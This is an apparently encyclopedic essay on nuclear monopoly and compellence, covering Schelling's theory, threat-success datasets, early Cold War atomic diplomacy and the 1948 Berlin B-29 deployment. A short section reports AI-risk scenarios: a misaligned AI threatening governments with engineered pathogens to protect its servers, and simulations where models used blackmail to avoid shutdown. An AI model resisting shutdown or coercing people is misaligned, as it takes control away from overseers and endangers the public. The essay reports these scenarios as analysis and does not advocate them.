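# Nuclear monopoly and the limited coercive value of one-sided nuclear threats

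## The question and the basic ideas of coercion

Nuclear coercion is the attempt to influence another state by threatening it, openly or by implication, with nuclear attack. It looks easiest under a nuclear monopoly, in which one side of a dispute has nuclear weapons and the other has none. The United States held a global monopoly from 1945, when it bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. Narrower monopolies have been common ever since, because nuclear-armed states have continued to have disputes with states that never built the bomb, such as Britain with Argentina, China with Vietnam, and the United States with Iran.

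By the count of the political scientists Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017), states with a nuclear monopoly over their target got their way in 16 percent of the threats they made, about half the rate for all other threats. In *Standoffs*, a chapter of their book *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy*, they dispute the argument that a target without nuclear weapons should back down because it cannot respond in kind. American threats did not free the spy ship *Pueblo* from North Korea in 1968, the merchant ship *Mayaguez* from Cambodia in 1975 or the embassy hostages from Iran in 1979, though in each case releasing the captives would have done little harm to the captor's security. Scholars still disagree about how to interpret these success rates, and Downes and Glaser (2026), in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, argue that a nuclear advantage can make a threat more effective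 when it takes the target by surprise.

### Deterrence and compellence

In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling divided coercion into two kinds. Deterrence is a threat meant to keep the target from starting something. Compellence is a threat meant to make the target change what it is doing or give something up.

Schelling's everyday example is a car parked across a street. The owner deters other people from driving through by leaving it there, and an approaching driver has to decide whether to crash. Suppose instead that the approaching driver wants the parked car out of the way and threatens to ram it. The choice to collide is still the approaching driver's, so the owner can stay put and see whether the threat is a bluff. To make the threat work, the approaching driver has to be going too fast to stop, yet still leave the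 owner enough time to start the engine and pull away.

John F. Kennedy made both a deterrent and a compellent nuclear threat during the Cuban missile crisis. In his address of October 22, 1962, he declared that the United States would treat any nuclear missile launched from Cuba against a country in the Western hemisphere as a Soviet attack on the United States, and would retaliate in full against the Soviet Union. This was deterrence, because Soviet leaders could comply simply by not firing. Kennedy also demanded "the prompt dismantlement and withdrawal of all offensive weapons in Cuba", and two days after the address American forces moved to DEFCON-2, their second-highest state of alert. *Compelling with the Bomb* (Downes and Glaser 2024) treats that alert as the nuclear threat behind the demand, which makes the demand and the alert together a case of compellence. Schelling read the crisis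 as starting with a failure of deterrence. Washington had warned Moscow not to put missiles in Cuba, but Moscow did so anyway, and Kennedy then had to act to get them removed, while the Soviets could simply leave them in place.

Most scholars think compellence is harder than deterrence, mainly, in Schelling's view, because the side that compels has to act first. A very large weapon makes this problem worse. A tripwire can threaten destruction out of all proportion to what it guards, because if it works it never goes off. But someone who threatens to set off a bomb unless another person moves may not be believed until it explodes, when the damage is already done. Milder pressure avoids this problem because it can be applied gradually, which an atomic bomb does not allow. When French troops refused to leave the Aosta Valley in northern Italy in June 1945, for example, Harry Truman cut off their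 American supplies until they left.

A demand for action must also specify details that a prohibition need not. "Go back," unlike "stop where you are," leaves open how far and by when. The target needs enough time to comply, but not so much that it can ignore the demand. Schelling insisted on a deadline, but Sechser (2011), in *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*, found that few compellent threats carry an explicit one, since leaders like to keep their options open. Compliance with a demand for action is also harder to disguise. Soviet leaders could always say that they had never meant to invade Western Europe, but they could hardly say that they had been about to take the missiles out of Cuba anyway. Sechser also collects explanations from other scholars, who point out that giving in may invite further demands, that it is humiliating, and that people mind losing what they have more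 than they enjoy gaining the same thing. All of these difficulties apply to non-nuclear threats too.

Whether a threat counts as deterrence or compellence depends on what one takes the status quo to be. In the 1950s, American officials saw their threats against China as deterrence, meant to protect Taiwan. As Sechser recounts, the political scientists Lebow and Stein objected that the same threats looked compellent from Beijing, because they aimed to make China accept the division of its country. Sechser addresses this problem by classifying threats according to material facts. A threat is compellent if the target would have to change something on the ground to comply, and deterrent if the target could comply by doing nothing. The rule gives some odd results. For example, a state that seizes an island and then warns off the previous owner counts as deterring. But two people who apply the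 rule will usually classify cases the same way.

### What the target has to believe

Nuclear superiority differs from monopoly in that both sides have nuclear weapons, but one has many more or better ones, as the United States did in 1962. Some writers use one term for both situations. In Good Authority's *Why nuclear superiority matters for compellence*, for example, a state counts as superior whether its opponent has fewer warheads or none. The distinction matters because only a monopoly rules out nuclear retaliation by the opponent itself. Even a monopoly does not rule out help from an ally. Vietnam had no nuclear weapons when China attacked it in 1979, but its ally the Soviet Union did, and it threatened China to try to make it withdraw.

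Having a weapon is not enough to coerce a target. The threat must also be credible, meaning that the target believes the other side will carry it out if the target refuses. Schelling illustrates this with a chemist in Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent* who carries nitroglycerin in his pocket. He walks past the London police unharmed because they believe he would blow himself up with it, and he says himself that the explosive would not protect him without that belief.

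Assurance is the target's belief that if it complies, the other side will spare it and ask for no more. "One more step and I shoot" deters only if the listener believes that standing still is safe. Deterrence has an advantage here too, because each day that the listener stays put and isn't shot confirms the promise. A state that says "move back a mile" cannot as easily prove that it won't demand a second mile.

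A simple calculation shows how credibility and assurance work together. Let *C* be the target's loss from complying and *H* its loss from the threatened attack. Let *p* be the chance of attack, as the target sees it, if it refuses, and *q* the chance if it complies. Other things aside, the target does better to comply only when *C* + *qH* < *pH*, or *C* < (*p* − *q*)*H*. Credibility is a high *p*, assurance is a low *q*, and fear of further demands adds to *C*. If the target expects an attack whatever it does, *p* and *q* are equal and no amount of destructive power gives it a reason to yield. The formula makes refusals more puzzling, because if a nuclear attack would be a thousand times as bad as the concession, a gap between *p* and *q* of just over one in a thousand should be enough. Governments that refused either saw a smaller gap or counted much more in *C* than the concession itself.

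The leaders of a threatened state may weigh their own gains and losses differently from those of the country. Schelling warned that leaders can have everything to lose by yielding even when the nation would gain. He thought that some of Hitler's generals could be coerced, though Hitler himself could not.

Resolve is how much loss and risk a party will accept over a disputed issue. In *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, a review of Sechser and Fuhrmann's book, the nuclear-policy scholar George Perkovich (2017) reports their argument that targets usually have more resolve than coercers, because targets are trying to keep what they hold while coercers are trying to get something new.

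The nuclear taboo is the widely shared belief that using nuclear weapons is wrong, which makes their use politically damaging. Perkovich ranks the international consequences of first use above every other reason why nuclear coercion is difficult, and Nina Tannenwald, discussing the same book in H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15*, also attributes the failures largely to norms. One-sided cases help test this explanation. *Nuclear Shibboleths* divides the explanations of why states have not used their nuclear weapons into two groups, fear of nuclear retaliation and moral constraint. A monopoly removes most of that fear, though not all of it if the target has a nuclear-armed ally, so fear explains less of a state's restraint when its target has no nuclear weapons.

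### What counts as success

A coercive threat succeeds when the target does what the coercer demanded, and does it because of the threat and before the coercer carries it out.

A threat has clearly failed when the target refuses outright. Britain told Argentina to leave the Falkland Islands in 1982, and Argentina stayed until British forces retook them. Partial compliance is harder to judge. Sechser grades compliance as full, partial or absent, and in their main test he and Fuhrmann count only full compliance as success. Compliance may also not last. Downes and Glaser count India's pressure on Pakistan in 2001 and 2002 over support for cross-border terrorism as a failure because Pakistan did very little and did not keep it up. Sometimes it is unclear what would count as compliance. When the United States began bombing North Vietnam in 1965, it wanted a weaker Viet Cong insurgency in the South,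 and Schelling suspected that neither government knew how far Hanoi could weaken it.

The causal condition is the hardest to apply. Iran rejected American demands for the embassy hostages in 1979 and released them in 1981, but Sechser does not credit the American threat of force because it had dissipated by then. In the Suez crisis of 1956, Britain and France halted their attack on Egypt after the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, sent letters that hinted at rocket strikes on both of them. Sechser's dataset records the threat to France as a success, while Downes and Glaser judge that both countries very likely stopped for other reasons. Participants' memoirs do not settle such questions. Perkovich remarks that memoirists early in the nuclear age tended to exaggerate how much the bomb had helped them, and that later ones have tended to omit their nuclear threats.

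Even when a nuclear-armed state's threat succeeds, its nuclear weapons may not have contributed. The United States used a threat to return Haiti's elected president to office in 1994, but that threat was purely conventional. Downes and Glaser therefore reserve the term "nuclear compellent threat" for a demand to change the status quo backed by an explicit or implied threat of nuclear use. An alert or a conspicuous missile deployment can imply such a threat. They find only ten nuclear compellent threats since 1945, so there is much less evidence than the hundreds of crises in some datasets would suggest.

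A state can also get everything it wanted after its attempt at coercion has failed. Iraq left Kuwait in 1991 because an American-led army drove it out. Many studies count this as a crisis victory, but Sechser and Fuhrmann object that the ultimatum had failed, since it was meant to avoid the war. Their objection rests on a distinction Schelling made earlier in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of *Arms and Influence*, between taking something by force, which does not require the enemy to comply, and using the power to hurt to bargain for it.

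Whether a coercive threat counts as a success can depend on how much force is allowed before the target complies. Sechser's 2011 article lists the Soviet Union's 1968 demand that Czechoslovakia reverse its political reforms as a success. Under the stricter rule that he and Fuhrmann later adopted, it is a failure because the Czechoslovak government complied only after some fighting. It counts as a success again if the rule allows force that killed fewer than 100 people. Japan in 1945 raises a different problem. The United States had already destroyed Hiroshima when Truman warned that more atomic bombs would follow, so any success should be attributed to the threat of further atomic bombing.

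### Why the question comes up about AI

Some writers on AI risk expect one-sided threats from a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its makers did not intend and would not endorse. In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies such risks, described a system that could kill most people with engineered pathogens and bargain with governments that would otherwise destroy the server farms it runs on. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) includes biological weapons and resistance to shutdown among the scenarios that worry people in the field. Salib (2025), in *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself*, describes simulations in which AI models resorted to blackmail to avoid shutdown or replacement, though they had nothing like a weapon of mass destruction. Shulman thought that such weapons could hold off many of the countermeasures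 governments might otherwise try, but that they would not be enough for a takeover on their own. Keeping governments away from the servers would be deterrence, the easier kind of coercion. Getting them to hand over resources or authority would be compellence, and governments would have great difficulty telling whether the system's promises of good treatment were true.

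## American pressure on the Soviet Union and Stalin's show of indifference, 1945–1947

At the Potsdam conference in July 1945, Truman told Stalin that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force. He did not say it was atomic or ask for anything. Witnesses disagree about Stalin's reply. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), the Stanford historian lists three versions. Truman remembered Stalin hoping that the Americans would use it against Japan, the British foreign secretary Anthony Eden heard only a thank-you, and Stalin's interpreter saw only a nod. Truman's aide George Elsey recalls, in the National Security Archive's *Elsey, George*, that Truman wanted to leave Potsdam before the bomb fell on Japan so that he would not have to answer Soviet questions.

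Stalin already knew about the American project from his spies, and had approved a small Soviet one. Three Soviet participants later wrote that he reacted at Potsdam by saying the Soviet project would have to speed up, or the Americans would use the bomb to shape the postwar settlement. But he ordered a crash program only after Hiroshima, signing a decree two weeks later, on August 20, that set up a special committee under Lavrenty Beria, who oversaw the secret police. Holloway writes in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962* that Stalin saw the bombing of Japan as a move against the Soviet Union, meant to deny it gains in the Far East and give Washington the upper hand in the settlement.

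### The London meeting and "tenacity and steadfastness"

James Byrnes, Truman's secretary of state, thought the bomb would help him put political pressure on the Soviet Union. In September 1945 he went to London to discuss the peace treaties with the other foreign ministers. Henry Stimson, the retiring secretary of war, doubted this would work. In a September 11 memorandum to Truman, the subject of History News Network's *Another September 11th* (2006), Stimson warned that negotiating with the weapon "rather ostentatiously on our hip" would make the Soviets more suspicious.

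Byrnes used almost the same image in London. Battle recounts in *Atomic Cowboys* (2026) that when the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, joked about whether Byrnes had an atomic bomb in his pocket, Byrnes reportedly replied, jokingly, that he would pull one out of his hip pocket if Molotov didn't stop stalling.

Molotov did not become more accommodating. In his *Telegram from Foreign Affairs of the USSR* (1945), sent on September 28, he agreed with Stalin that letting the meeting fail would be better than making significant concessions to Byrnes. He proposed asking for concessions instead, including American diplomatic relations with the Soviet-backed governments of Romania and Bulgaria. The British then offered new terms. Molotov reported in his *Telegram from the People's Commissar for Foreign Affairs of the USSR* (1945) that the British ambassador to Moscow had offered to send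 a new envoy to both countries and to recognize their governments if the envoy's findings were favorable. The meeting ended on October 2 without agreement.

Stalin soon made this conduct a general rule. On December 9, 1945, he telegraphed Molotov and three other senior colleagues, calling for a policy of "tenacity and steadfastness" toward the United States and Britain. He thought Molotov had been too soft. In Holloway's paraphrase to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, Stalin argued that the Western powers would keep intimidating the Soviet Union if they believed they could.

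On this reasoning, even a frightened government should look unimpressed. Byrnes could see whether Soviet positions changed after Hiroshima, but not how much the bomb worried Stalin. If Molotov had given way over Romania, Byrnes would have learned that nuclear pressure worked and would have had good reason to try it again over Germany or Turkey.

Stalin also had little reason to expect an attack if he refused. Holloway finds that Truman made no explicit nuclear threats against the Soviet Union. Stalin saw no immediate danger of war with a country that was demobilizing, and he expected the next world war in twenty or thirty years. Refusing therefore did him little harm at first, but it did more later because Soviet displays of toughness, above all the Berlin blockade, helped bring about NATO.

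Soviet leaders kept to this position in public. *Stalin, the Politburo, and the Onset of the Cold War 1945-1946* (Resis, 1988) describes a November 1945 speech in which Molotov said that no country could keep a technical secret for long, and promised that the Soviet Union would have atomic energy too. In February 1946 Georgy Malenkov, another member of Stalin's circle, told foreign opponents to stop trying to frighten a country that did not frighten easily. Later that year Stalin told the journalist Alexander Werth that atomic bombs were meant to scare people with weak nerves.

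Stalin was much less dismissive with his scientists. The historian James Abrahamson, in a 2002 article in *American Diplomacy*, quotes him telling them that Hiroshima had "shaken the whole world" and that a Soviet bomb would remove a great danger. In January 1946 Stalin told Igor Kurchatov, the bomb project's scientific head, to work on a Russian scale and spare no expense. Stalin's private remarks to foreign communists were closer to the public line. In November 1945 he told the Polish leader Władysław Gomułka that armies, not atomic bombs, decide wars, though he also had reason to reassure Gomułka.

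The resources Stalin committed are better evidence of what he believed. Holloway estimates that the Soviet project employed at most about a thousand people in early 1945. By 1951, according to official figures he gave the Atomic Heritage Foundation, it involved more than 600,000. About 200,000 were mining uranium in Eastern Europe, mostly in East Germany, and over 100,000 were prospecting and mining in the Soviet Union. Over 200,000 worked in construction, and about 100,000 in the laboratories and plants. When the crash program began, the country had just lost 26 or 27 million people in the war, and its leaders did not know where they would find enough uranium.

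### The limits of the American arsenal

The American monopoly was much weaker in practice than it looked from outside. In September 1945 the Army Air Forces asked for at least 123 atomic bombs, and ideally 466, when the country had material for only one or two. Production then rose slowly. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher stockpile counts than the government has since declassified. The table shows both sets of figures, with one of the main limits in each year.

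| Year | Bombs, declassified figures | Bombs, Gartner's figures | A main limit on their use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 | The scientists who could assemble a bomb were going home |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 | The Army formed its first assembly unit only in August |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 | Only 22 available B-29s could carry an atomic bomb |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 | B-29s needed overseas bases to reach Soviet targets and return |
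| 1949 | 170 | 235 | Military planners did not expect an atomic attack to bring surrender |

Most of these bombs existed only as parts. The main type was the Fat Man, the design that destroyed Nagasaki, and according to Abrahamson a team of scientific experts needed about a week to assemble one. Its batteries had to be removed and recharged after three days. The polonium in the device that started the chain reaction lost half its strength in about four months. In August 1946 Norris Bradbury, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, warned that in an emergency it would take longer to collect and train an assembly crew than to make the parts. The Army activated a special battalion in New Mexico that month. The battalion held its first major field exercise in November 1947, flying the parts of six bombs to an airfield in Utah and finishing them there. Someone who was present recalled that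 Truman "looked grim and gray" when he learned the true state of the stockpile in 1947.

The bomber force was in no better condition. Strategic Air Command, which was supposed to deliver the bombs, had half its intended manpower in 1947, and the civilian Atomic Energy Commission controlled the weapons. Battle describes Broiler, a war plan from that year that called for dropping 34 bombs on 24 cities, seven of them on Moscow. Secrecy forced the planners to guess the size of the stockpile, and they assumed at least 100 bombs, about twice the number that existed in June 1948. Some crews would have had to fly one-way missions, and their target folders were often out of date.

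In May 1949 a committee of officers studied the likely effects of an atomic attack on seventy Soviet urban areas lasting about thirty days. In *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*, Harmon, Rice and colleagues assumed that every bomb would reach its target. They estimated that the attack would reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent, though not permanently, and kill up to 2.7 million people. They concluded that it would not in itself make the Soviet Union capitulate or critically weaken its leaders' control, and that it would probably make most of the population more willing to fight. Even so, the committee wanted to use the bomb early in any war, because nothing else could do serious damage so quickly. The Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed in general, but regarded the psychological conclusions as informed opinion.

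The committee was judging the effect of an attack during a war, not the effect of a threat. A government may give up something minor to avoid even an attack that would not make it surrender. Still, the estimated death toll was about a tenth of Soviet losses in the war with Germany, which Stalin's government had survived.

The Soviet Union could also retaliate without atomic bombs, by sending its army west. By 1948 it had 175 divisions, plus 75 from Eastern Europe, while the Western side had fewer than 20. Harmon and colleagues did not expect the bombing to seriously impair the first Soviet advances into Western Europe and the Middle East, though fuel shortages would slow the Soviet forces later. American planners expected to lose most of Western Europe and then to fight their way back, much as in the Second World War. So if the United States had carried out a nuclear threat, its allies would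 have suffered much of the harm.

Moscow probably knew some of these limits, although the exact number of bombs was one of Washington's most closely guarded secrets. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) quotes a 1949 speech by Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the Atomic Energy Act, who complained that only a few people knew whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred. But in 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a Los Alamos physicist who spied for the Soviet Union, gave his contact monthly production figures for uranium and plutonium, which Soviet scientists could use to estimate the maximum number of bombs. American demobilization was public, and two Soviet observers watched the atomic tests in the Pacific in 1946.

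Stalin could not have learned from production figures how few crews and aircraft were ready. His planners nevertheless saw a future war much as the Americans did. Holloway infers from fragmentary evidence that in 1950 Soviet planners expected that an American atomic air offensive would not defeat the Soviet Union, while its army pushed the Western powers out of Europe and the Middle East.

### The supposed ultimatum over Iran

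Some accounts credit the monopoly with one clear success, the Soviet withdrawal from northern Iran in 1946. A wartime treaty required Soviet troops to leave by March 2, but they stayed in Iranian Azerbaijan, where Moscow had organized a separatist movement. On March 24 Moscow announced that they would leave, and they were gone by early May. TIME later printed a story that Senator Henry Jackson said he had heard from Truman. Jackson said Truman summoned the Soviet ambassador, Andrei Gromyko, and told him the United States would drop the bomb unless the troops left within 48 hours. According to Jackson, the troops moved within 24 hours.

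Truman himself gave a different account at a news conference in April 1952, saying that he had sent Stalin an ultimatum and threatened to send more American forces (Truman Library, 1952). He did not mention the atomic bomb. He was also unsure of the date, first placing the episode in 1945, before the Potsdam conference, and then accepting that it might have been 1946. A White House spokesman explained later that day that Truman had never sent a formal ultimatum, only a diplomatic note delivered in Moscow on March 6, 1946.

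*Truman's Ultimatum to Stalin on the 1946 Azerbaijan Crisis* (James Thorpe, 1978) calls the ultimatum a myth. The strongest language in the American note was that the United States could not "remain indifferent" and earnestly hoped Soviet forces would leave. Truman later said he had sent a separate, blunter message through Averell Harriman, the outgoing ambassador to Moscow. Harriman could not recall it and said he had been on his way home at the time. George Kennan, who was running the embassy, did not see how Truman could have sent it. In 1969 the State Department's historians reported finding no record of an ultimatum in State or Defense Department files. Thorpe suggests that Truman may have confused an alert of American forces with a message to Stalin. Historians had meanwhile repeated the story, apparently without noticing the denials.

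Stalin gave other reasons for leaving Iran. In his *Letter, I. V. Stalin to Cde. Pishevari* (1946), he told the disappointed leader of the Azerbaijani separatists that keeping troops in Iran gave Britain and the United States an excuse to keep theirs in countries such as Egypt, Greece and China. He also thought Iran was not ready for revolution, and that it would be better to extract concessions from its prime minister, Ahmad Qavam. The letter does not mention an American threat or the bomb. That omission is not conclusive, since Stalin would hardly have told a client that Washington had scared him. But documents in the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *The Iran/Azerbaijian Crisis, 1946* also describe an agreement that traded the withdrawal for Iranian oil concessions.

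Stalin may still have been more careful in Iran because the United States had the bomb. That would be an effect of American strength in general, not a successful nuclear threat.

### International control and proposals for an ultimatum

Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that the two governments did not discuss the substance of the atomic problem between Hiroshima and June 1946. That month Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, presented a plan for international control to a United Nations commission. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities and inspect every country, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working, so the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and give up its project while the Americans still had bombs,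 relying on their promise to disarm. The Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs first, with controls afterward, and the negotiations failed.

The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued in articles and speeches between 1945 and 1948 that the United States and its allies should use the monopoly much more directly. They should press the Soviet Union to accept international control of atomic weapons, and be ready to risk war if it refused. He expected Moscow to give in, but told the BBC in 1959 that nobody can make such a threat without being prepared to have the bluff called. Winston Churchill, then out of office, was harsher. In April 1948 he told the American ambassador in London that the West should order the Soviets out of Berlin and eastern Germany, and destroy their cities if they stayed.

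These were proposals for compellence, but Leslie Groves, the general who had run the American bomb project, was closer to recommending preventive war. In January 1946 he wrote that if the United States were truly realistic, it would destroy the atomic plants of any country that was not a firm ally before that country could build a bomb.

Washington adopted none of these ideas, in part because American forces were too weak. An ultimatum needs a plausible plan for what happens after a refusal, and planners expected a long war that would begin with the loss of most of Western Europe. Truman was also cutting the military budget and, Battle notes, feared that rearmament would provoke the Soviets into war. The matter also did not seem urgent, because officials believed they had more time than they did. The Soviet test of August 1949 came several years earlier than the CIA had thought probable.

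Preventive war also faced political and moral objections. *NSC 68*, a strategy paper that Truman's advisers wrote in 1950 after the Soviet atomic test, rejected it partly because atomic attacks alone would probably not make the Soviet leadership surrender, and partly because many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant.

### Caution and stubbornness

Holloway concludes that the bomb made Soviet leaders more cautious but also less willing to compromise, because they feared looking easy to intimidate. The evidence that it made them less willing to compromise is more direct. Molotov held out in London, and in his December telegram Stalin gave the fear of further intimidation as a reason for holding out. But the bomb may have reinforced a habit Stalin already had, since the allies were quarreling over Poland before Hiroshima.

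Stalin's caution is harder to attribute to the bomb, because he had other reasons to avoid a war. Resis reports that in September 1945 Stalin told the American senator Claude Pepper that his people were too tired to make war on anybody, and that he hoped for a large American loan. The political scientist John Mueller argued in 1988 that the memory of the Second World War and general satisfaction with its outcome would have kept the peace even without nuclear weapons. The historian Gar Alperovitz gives the bomb more weight, mainly for its effect on Washington. In *Atomic Diplomacy* (1965), he argued that the bomb gave Truman and Byrnes the confidence to take a harder line over Eastern Europe.

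Byrnes's expectations in London fit Alperovitz's account, and Soviet exhaustion fits Mueller's. Only Holloway's account of the three explains why Stalin put so much effort into appearing unafraid. Holloway thinks the bomb worsened relations that would have been tense in any case, but he does not treat it as the cause of the Cold War.

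## B-29 bombers in Britain during the Berlin blockade, 1948

In 1948 the wartime allies still occupied Germany, and Berlin lay deep inside the Soviet zone. The United States, Britain and France each held a sector in the west of the city. The three sectors had about two million German residents and a garrison of roughly five battalions without heavy weapons. Between June 19 and June 24, Soviet authorities closed the roads, railways and waterways that linked these sectors to western Germany, leaving only the air corridors open.

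The immediate cause of the blockade was a new currency for the western zones, but Stalin objected mainly to the plan behind it, which was to create a West German state. The Western powers had agreed to this plan in London on June 1, and Soviet leaders expected the new state to join a bloc against them. In *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, the political scientist Paul Avey quotes Molotov as saying that to lose in Germany would be to have lost the last war. When Western ambassadors met Stalin on August 3, he refused to lift the blockade in return for talks about the currency alone, telling them that there would be nothing left to discuss once a West German government existed.

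The blockade was an attempt at compellence by a state without the bomb against the only state that had it. Stalin hoped that the Western powers would negotiate over Germany to keep Berlin. If they refused, they might have to leave the city and lose prestige. The timing is puzzling, because Soviet scientists were making rapid progress and tested a bomb only fourteen months later. If Stalin feared a nuclear attack, he had good reason to wait until he could retaliate in kind.

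### The July deployment

The British first suggested sending bombers. Roger Miller's Air Force history *To Save a City* traces the proposal to June 26, when the British foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, told the American ambassador in London that an airlift would buy time for negotiations. He also recommended sending heavy bombers to show the Soviets that the West was serious. General Lucius Clay, the American military governor in Germany, heard about this from his British counterpart and asked for a group of B-29s the next day. Truman approved on June 28. The British Cabinet agreed on July 13 to accept two groups, and about sixty aircraft from South Dakota and Florida landed on July 17 and 18.

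British airfields could take the B-29s because of an informal arrangement from the summer of 1946. *The American bomb in Britain* (2016) says the arrangement was meant to let American aircraft launch an atomic strike on the Soviet Union from England. The British then lengthened and widened the runways at several bases.

Officials were vague in public about why the bombers had come. According to the N.Z. Press Association's *Blockade of Berlin*, printed on July 19, the American embassy announced that sixty B-29 Superfortresses would be in Britain on temporary duty. Air Force officials in Washington would say only that the move was part of the "normal training programme". Political circles in London saw it as a major show of force over Berlin, and the press reported it that way.

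None of the aircraft could carry an atomic bomb, and the two groups brought no atomic weapons with them. A B-29 needed special modifications to carry one, and Miller notes that only the 509th Bombardment Group in New Mexico had modified aircraft, none of which went to Europe until July 1949. The bombers could still drop ordinary bombs, and the Air Force's chief of staff, Hoyt Vandenberg, had been trying for some time to get more of Strategic Air Command's units to Europe. The Air Force extended the thirty-day visit to sixty days and then to ninety, and by November the British Air Ministry was assuming that the Americans would stay long term.

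### What Soviet intelligence could have known

Soviet intelligence, which had well-placed sources in the British and French governments, reported the arrival of both bomber groups. Miller considers it unclear whether Soviet leaders knew that the aircraft had no atomic weapons, while Avey thinks they probably did. An analyst could infer this from the groups' identities only by also knowing that the aircraft modified to carry atomic bombs all belonged to a different group.

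Stalin's advisers told him what he wanted to hear, so even good information did not always reach him in a useful form. In September 1948 Bevin told the Cabinet that British forces would stay in Berlin whatever happened. The Soviets obtained his remarks almost immediately, but the reports Stalin received emphasized disagreements between Britain and the United States.

The truth about the B-29s may not have mattered much to Soviet leaders. Avey argues that they learned nothing new from the deployment because they already expected the United States to use atomic bombs in any war. On June 9, before the blockade began, the Soviet embassy protested a *Newsweek* article that drew on remarks by the head of Strategic Air Command and discussed plans to bomb Soviet cities. On June 30 the Politburo, the Soviet Union's top decision-making body, approved new air defenses, mainly for Moscow. Truman had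 approved the deployment only two days earlier, and the public announcement was still two weeks away, so the Politburo was probably responding to a general fear of American air attack.

### Truman, custody of the bombs and NSC 30

The Air Force could not have armed the B-29s with atomic bombs on its own authority, since only the president could order the Atomic Energy Commission to release them. On July 21, three days after the last bombers landed, Secretary of Defense James Forrestal asked Truman to give the armed forces custody of the entire stockpile.

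Wellerstein (2025), in *The Most Awful Responsibility*, describes the meeting using the diary of David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman. Truman said the bomb "isn't a military weapon", because it killed women, children and unarmed people, and that the country should not use it unless it absolutely had to. Forrestal's diary entry, *Meeting at the White House Atom Bomb Custody* (1948), records that Truman regarded the decision to use the bomb as his own responsibility and meant to keep it. Two days later Truman told his cabinet he had refused the request.

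The armed forces also wanted to know whether they could count on using the bomb. In May, Army Secretary Kenneth Royall asked for a firm policy, and the National Security Council responded in September with a paper called NSC 30. NSC 30 concluded that the armed forces must be ready to use atomic weapons promptly in a war and should plan accordingly. It left the decision to use them to the president and recommended against deciding in advance whether, when or in what circumstances he should do so. One reason was that the Soviets might hear of any official debate, and the council did not want them to have "the slightest reason" to think the United States might hold back.

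Some officials thought the decision was less open than it looked. Butterworth, in *Memorandum by the Director of the Office of Far Eastern Affairs*, objected that the paper "actually decides the issue". He argued that if the armed forces planned on using atomic weapons, they would have little choice but to recommend them in a major war, and the president would have to agree. Allen (1948), in *Memorandum by the Assistant Secretary of State for Public Affairs*, thought the American public might force a reluctant president to use the bomb to save American lives.

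Truman tacitly approved the paper in September. A few days later, military leaders briefed him on plans to build storage for atomic bombs in Britain, which would save ten days in an emergency. He told them he prayed he would never have to order the use of the bombs, but would do so if necessary.

### Deterrence and the airlift

The bombers may have helped deter Soviet forces from attacking the airlift. Moscow had at least considered closing the air corridors. Miller quotes a telegram to Molotov from April 17, during an earlier and milder round of restrictions, which listed limits on air traffic as a later step. The Soviets never took that step. They harassed Western pilots, sometimes dazzling them with searchlights, but they did not shoot down transports or jam the airlift's radar. Soviet officers also kept working with Western officers at the center that managed flights into the city.

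Much of the Soviet restraint had causes other than the B-29s. On April 5 a Soviet fighter had collided with a British airliner near Berlin, killing everyone on board. Clay and his British counterpart ordered fighter escorts for their transports, and the Soviet commander then promised not to interfere with the air corridors, more than three months before the B-29s arrived. Soviet officials also expected the airlift to fail, as the German airlift to Stalingrad had.

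By the winter the airlift was succeeding, yet Soviet forces still left it alone. Fear of war better explains that later restraint, and the American nuclear monopoly made war more frightening. Both Miller and Avey give the monopoly some credit for Soviet caution, but it is much harder to credit the sixty B-29s in particular.

The Soviet army deterred the United States too. Clay wanted to send an armed convoy up the highway to Berlin, but his British counterpart told him that this would mean war. In late July, Forrestal reported in *The Secretary of Defense (Forrestal) to the Secretary of State* that the Joint Chiefs of Staff did not recommend a convoy, because it risked a war for which the country was unprepared. Neither side used force first, which the Western powers would have had to do to break the blockade on the ground and the Soviets to extend it to the air.

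### How the blockade ended

The bombers did not compel Stalin to lift the blockade, which continued for almost ten months after they landed. But this was a weak test of whether nuclear threats can compel an opponent, because Washington made little effort to use the bombers that way. *The Secretary of State to the Embassy in the United Kingdom*, a State Department telegram of July 20, contains a draft message to Stalin proposed by Secretary of State George Marshall. The draft warned that coercion could lead to war and said that the Western powers would not leave Berlin under duress, but it did not mention the bomb or the B-29s. Marshall also told the embassy that the United States would use "any means that may be necessary". Charles Bohlen, a State Department official, had crossed out the next words, "whatever the consequences".

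The airlift did far more than the B-29s to defeat the blockade. On July 22 the National Security Council added 75 large C-54 transports to it, according to the U.S. State Department's *Record of Teletype Conference Between the Department of State and the Embassy* (1948). By the time the airlift ended in September 1949, its crews had made nearly 280,000 flights and delivered more than two million tons of supplies. The military history site Weapons and Warfare also points to economic sanctions, which had cut imports into the Soviet zone by almost half and were hurting its economy by January 1949. Secret talks began in February, and the Soviets lifted the blockade on May 12.

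In return, the Western powers agreed to a meeting of the four foreign ministers on Germany. As early as July 24, Douglas (1948) reported in *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Douglas) to the Secretary of State* that such a meeting was the only thing Bevin would offer Stalin for lifting the blockade. At the meeting, the Soviets accepted an obligation to keep the land and water routes to Berlin working normally, but they did not stop the creation of a West German state.

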